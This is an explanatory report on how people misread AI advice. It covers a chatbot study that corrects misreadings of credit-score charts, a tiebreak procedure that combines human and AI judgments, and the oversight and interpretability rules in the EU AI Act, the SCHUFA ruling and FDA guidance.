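Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot, Explanation Navigator, to address misreadings directly. They had first tried giving people more information. The nine people they interviewed saw all three explanations of a credit score side by side, then used an ordinary chatbot that fetched whichever chart answered their question. Many kept their original misreadings. One participant had wrongly used a response curve to rank the facts about an applicant by importance. When the importance chart seemed to match that ranking, the participant took it as proof that the curve could be read this way.

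Research on how people give up misconceptions suggests that they need to hear what is wrong with the old idea as well as what the right one is. Explanation Navigator does both, in four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks this against a stored description of what the current chart can and cannot support.
3. If the chart can't answer the question, it explains why not.
4. It then shows a chart that can.

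A language model handles the conversation, but ordinary programs calculate the charts, so the model has no need to invent figures.

In the online study, some participants used a restricted version that stopped after the third step. Everyone with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. They then took a test on new applicants with the chatbot switched off. The table shows how often people recognised that a chart could not answer a question.

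| Help before the test | Importance charts | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that explains the chart's limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable chart | 66% | 61% |

People whose chatbot kept telling them "this chart can't show that" also improved on the questions that the charts could answer, from 68% to 80% for importance charts and by a similar amount for response curves. They seem to have learned where the charts' limits were, rather than just to answer "cannot tell" more often. The two chatbot groups spent about the same time on the study, so extra time doesn't explain why the full version did better than the restricted one.

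The test came soon after the conversation and measured understanding of the charts, with no decision depending on it. The method also needs someone to write down in advance which conclusions each output can support, which is manageable for three kinds of chart but much harder for a chatbot's free-form advice. The system can correct a misreading only if a question reveals it. Participants had to ask questions, but a confident reader at work may never ask any.

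### Combining judgments so that nobody has to read the advice

Berger and colleagues' procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, spares people from having to decide what an AI's "high risk" means or how far to trust it. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and a second person, also right 70% of the time, settles their disagreements. If all errors are independent, the first person and the AI are both right in 560 of 1,000 cases. They disagree in 380, and the AI is right in 240 of those. The second person correctly sides with the AI in 168 cases and with the first person in 98. That makes 826 correct answers in total, compared with 800 for the AI alone.

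In practice, errors overlap, so the gain is smaller. If tiebreakers sided with the AI at the same rates as in the data, the example would give 796 correct answers, compared with 754 when people receive the AI's answer as advice.

Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 yes-or-no judgments by 1,229 people on skin lesions, colonoscopies, news headlines, deepfake videos, reviews and rearrests. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI, worked out what the procedure would have decided, and compared those decisions with the answers of people who had received AI advice. The procedure did better in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.3.

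Explaining the AI's advice usually did not make people as accurate as the procedure. Four of the datasets included people who had seen explanations, in 16 different versions. The procedure was more accurate than people shown explanations in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. For dermatologists judging skin lesions, explanations did not improve accuracy over plain advice, while the procedure improved it by three points.

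Part of the gain comes from the extra person, who had to step in for 22% to 49% of cases. A fairer test would give the advised group the same staff time, perhaps by sending the hardest cases to a second advised person. Hospitals could keep the cost down by reserving senior doctors for tiebreaks. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, people did worse than they would have with ordinary advice.

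The procedure also gives less protection against the AI's mistakes. It was about 10 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the procedure would be less accurate overall once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. It is also a poor choice when people are close to guessing. All three cases where it was less accurate than explained advice involved fake hotel reviews, which people spotted 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If their errors were independent, the procedure would be right about 70% of the time on these reviews, well below the AI alone.

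A tiebreak requires a small set of possible answers, a second qualified person, and time to ask them. In an emergency, there may be no such person available and no time to ask. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually has no independent diagnosis to compare with its answer, and a question like "what should I do about my pension?" has too many possible answers for a tiebreak. People making these decisions still have to interpret the advice.

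### The EU's duty to make output interpretable

The EU's AI Act makes suppliers and overseers share responsibility for preventing misreading. It classes AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit assessment and policing as high-risk. Article 13, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, "correctly interpret" its output, and disregard or reverse it.

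Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A supplier that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly, so an alert that confuses clinicians today could stay in use for years.

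Article 14 requires suppliers to make correct interpretation possible, but not to check that it happens. The amending regulation also softened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations must now "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. So a hospital could receive a well-documented system, train its staff, and never find out that half of them take "high risk" to mean "probably has sepsis".

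A hospital could use the experiments' methods to test whether staff misread its alerts. It could show them real alerts, ask what share are correct, and include questions that the alerts can't answer, as Xuan and colleagues did with their charts.

Awareness of automation bias looks like a weak safeguard by itself. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, participants had read a warning, and most noticed that the AI was making mistakes, but they followed its advice almost as often as unwarned people did. The Act mentions only over-reliance, but in Berger and colleagues' data, the more common problem was that people rejected good advice. An overseer trained only to be suspicious might reject more of it.

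The law also gives overseers a particularly hard job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that human oversight is meant for risks that remain after suppliers have met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data quality. The remaining mistakes are likely to be in difficult cases, which people often find difficult too.

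When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This resembles the hybrid confirmation tree, except that both checkers know what the AI concluded. Even tiebreakers who hadn't seen the AI's answer repeated its mistake 53% of the time, so a second checker probably adds less protection than it seems to. The check would be stronger if each person first picked the match from several similar faces without knowing the AI's choice.

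### When a score counts as a decision

EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. When someone who had been refused a loan asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated their score, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected the argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because they would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender usually doesn't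 know how the agency calculated the score.

This ruling requires far fewer assumptions about readers than the AI Act does. It applies whether or not the loan officer understands the score, because it depends on how much the score affects the outcome. That fits the evidence from Kentucky, where recommendations changed judges' decisions even when they gave the judges no new information.

However, it is hard to measure whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of them anyway after looking at their income and debts, the score changed only five decisions. If they would have refused only 30, it changed 65. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to have officers decide some applications without the score, as in the Wisconsin bail trial.

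The ruling also gives companies a reason to play down the influence of a score. A lender can list other factors in every file, much as the judge in the Loomis case pointed to independent reasons for the sentence. The lender may list those factors sincerely, but the list can't show whether it would have made the same decision without the score.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether clinicians can check the advice they get from software helps determine whether the FDA regulates that software as a medical device. According to the FDA, a 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists the conditions for exclusion. One is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its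 recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The current FDA guidance, which isn't legally binding, dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier.

The FDA recommends that suppliers meet this condition by stating the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The National Law Review reports that the FDA also considers how far the software automates the decision and how urgent the decision is, and both are sensible factors because a clinician with seconds to act can't review much.

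Clinicians may not review the basis for an AI's advice even when they can. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A description of how the software was developed is unlikely to make checking that easy at the bedside. The radiologists who counted the evidence from the same X-ray twice knew the basis for the AI's predictions but still combined them badly with their own.

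Accurate disclosures can mislead a clinician if she mistakes a model's headline accuracy for the share of its alerts that are correct. The list of inputs may help her avoid counting evidence twice, because it can show, for example, that the software has already factored in a patient's fever.

The condition also concerns what the software is intended for, and a supplier can intend clinicians to think for themselves while most of them click "accept". Relying primarily on software isn't always bad, since a clinician who is less accurate than the system may help her patients by following it more. The guidance doesn't forbid software intended to be relied on this way, but leaves it subject to regulation as a device. That is reasonable, because if the clinician can't check the advice, somebody else should have checked the system before it reached her.
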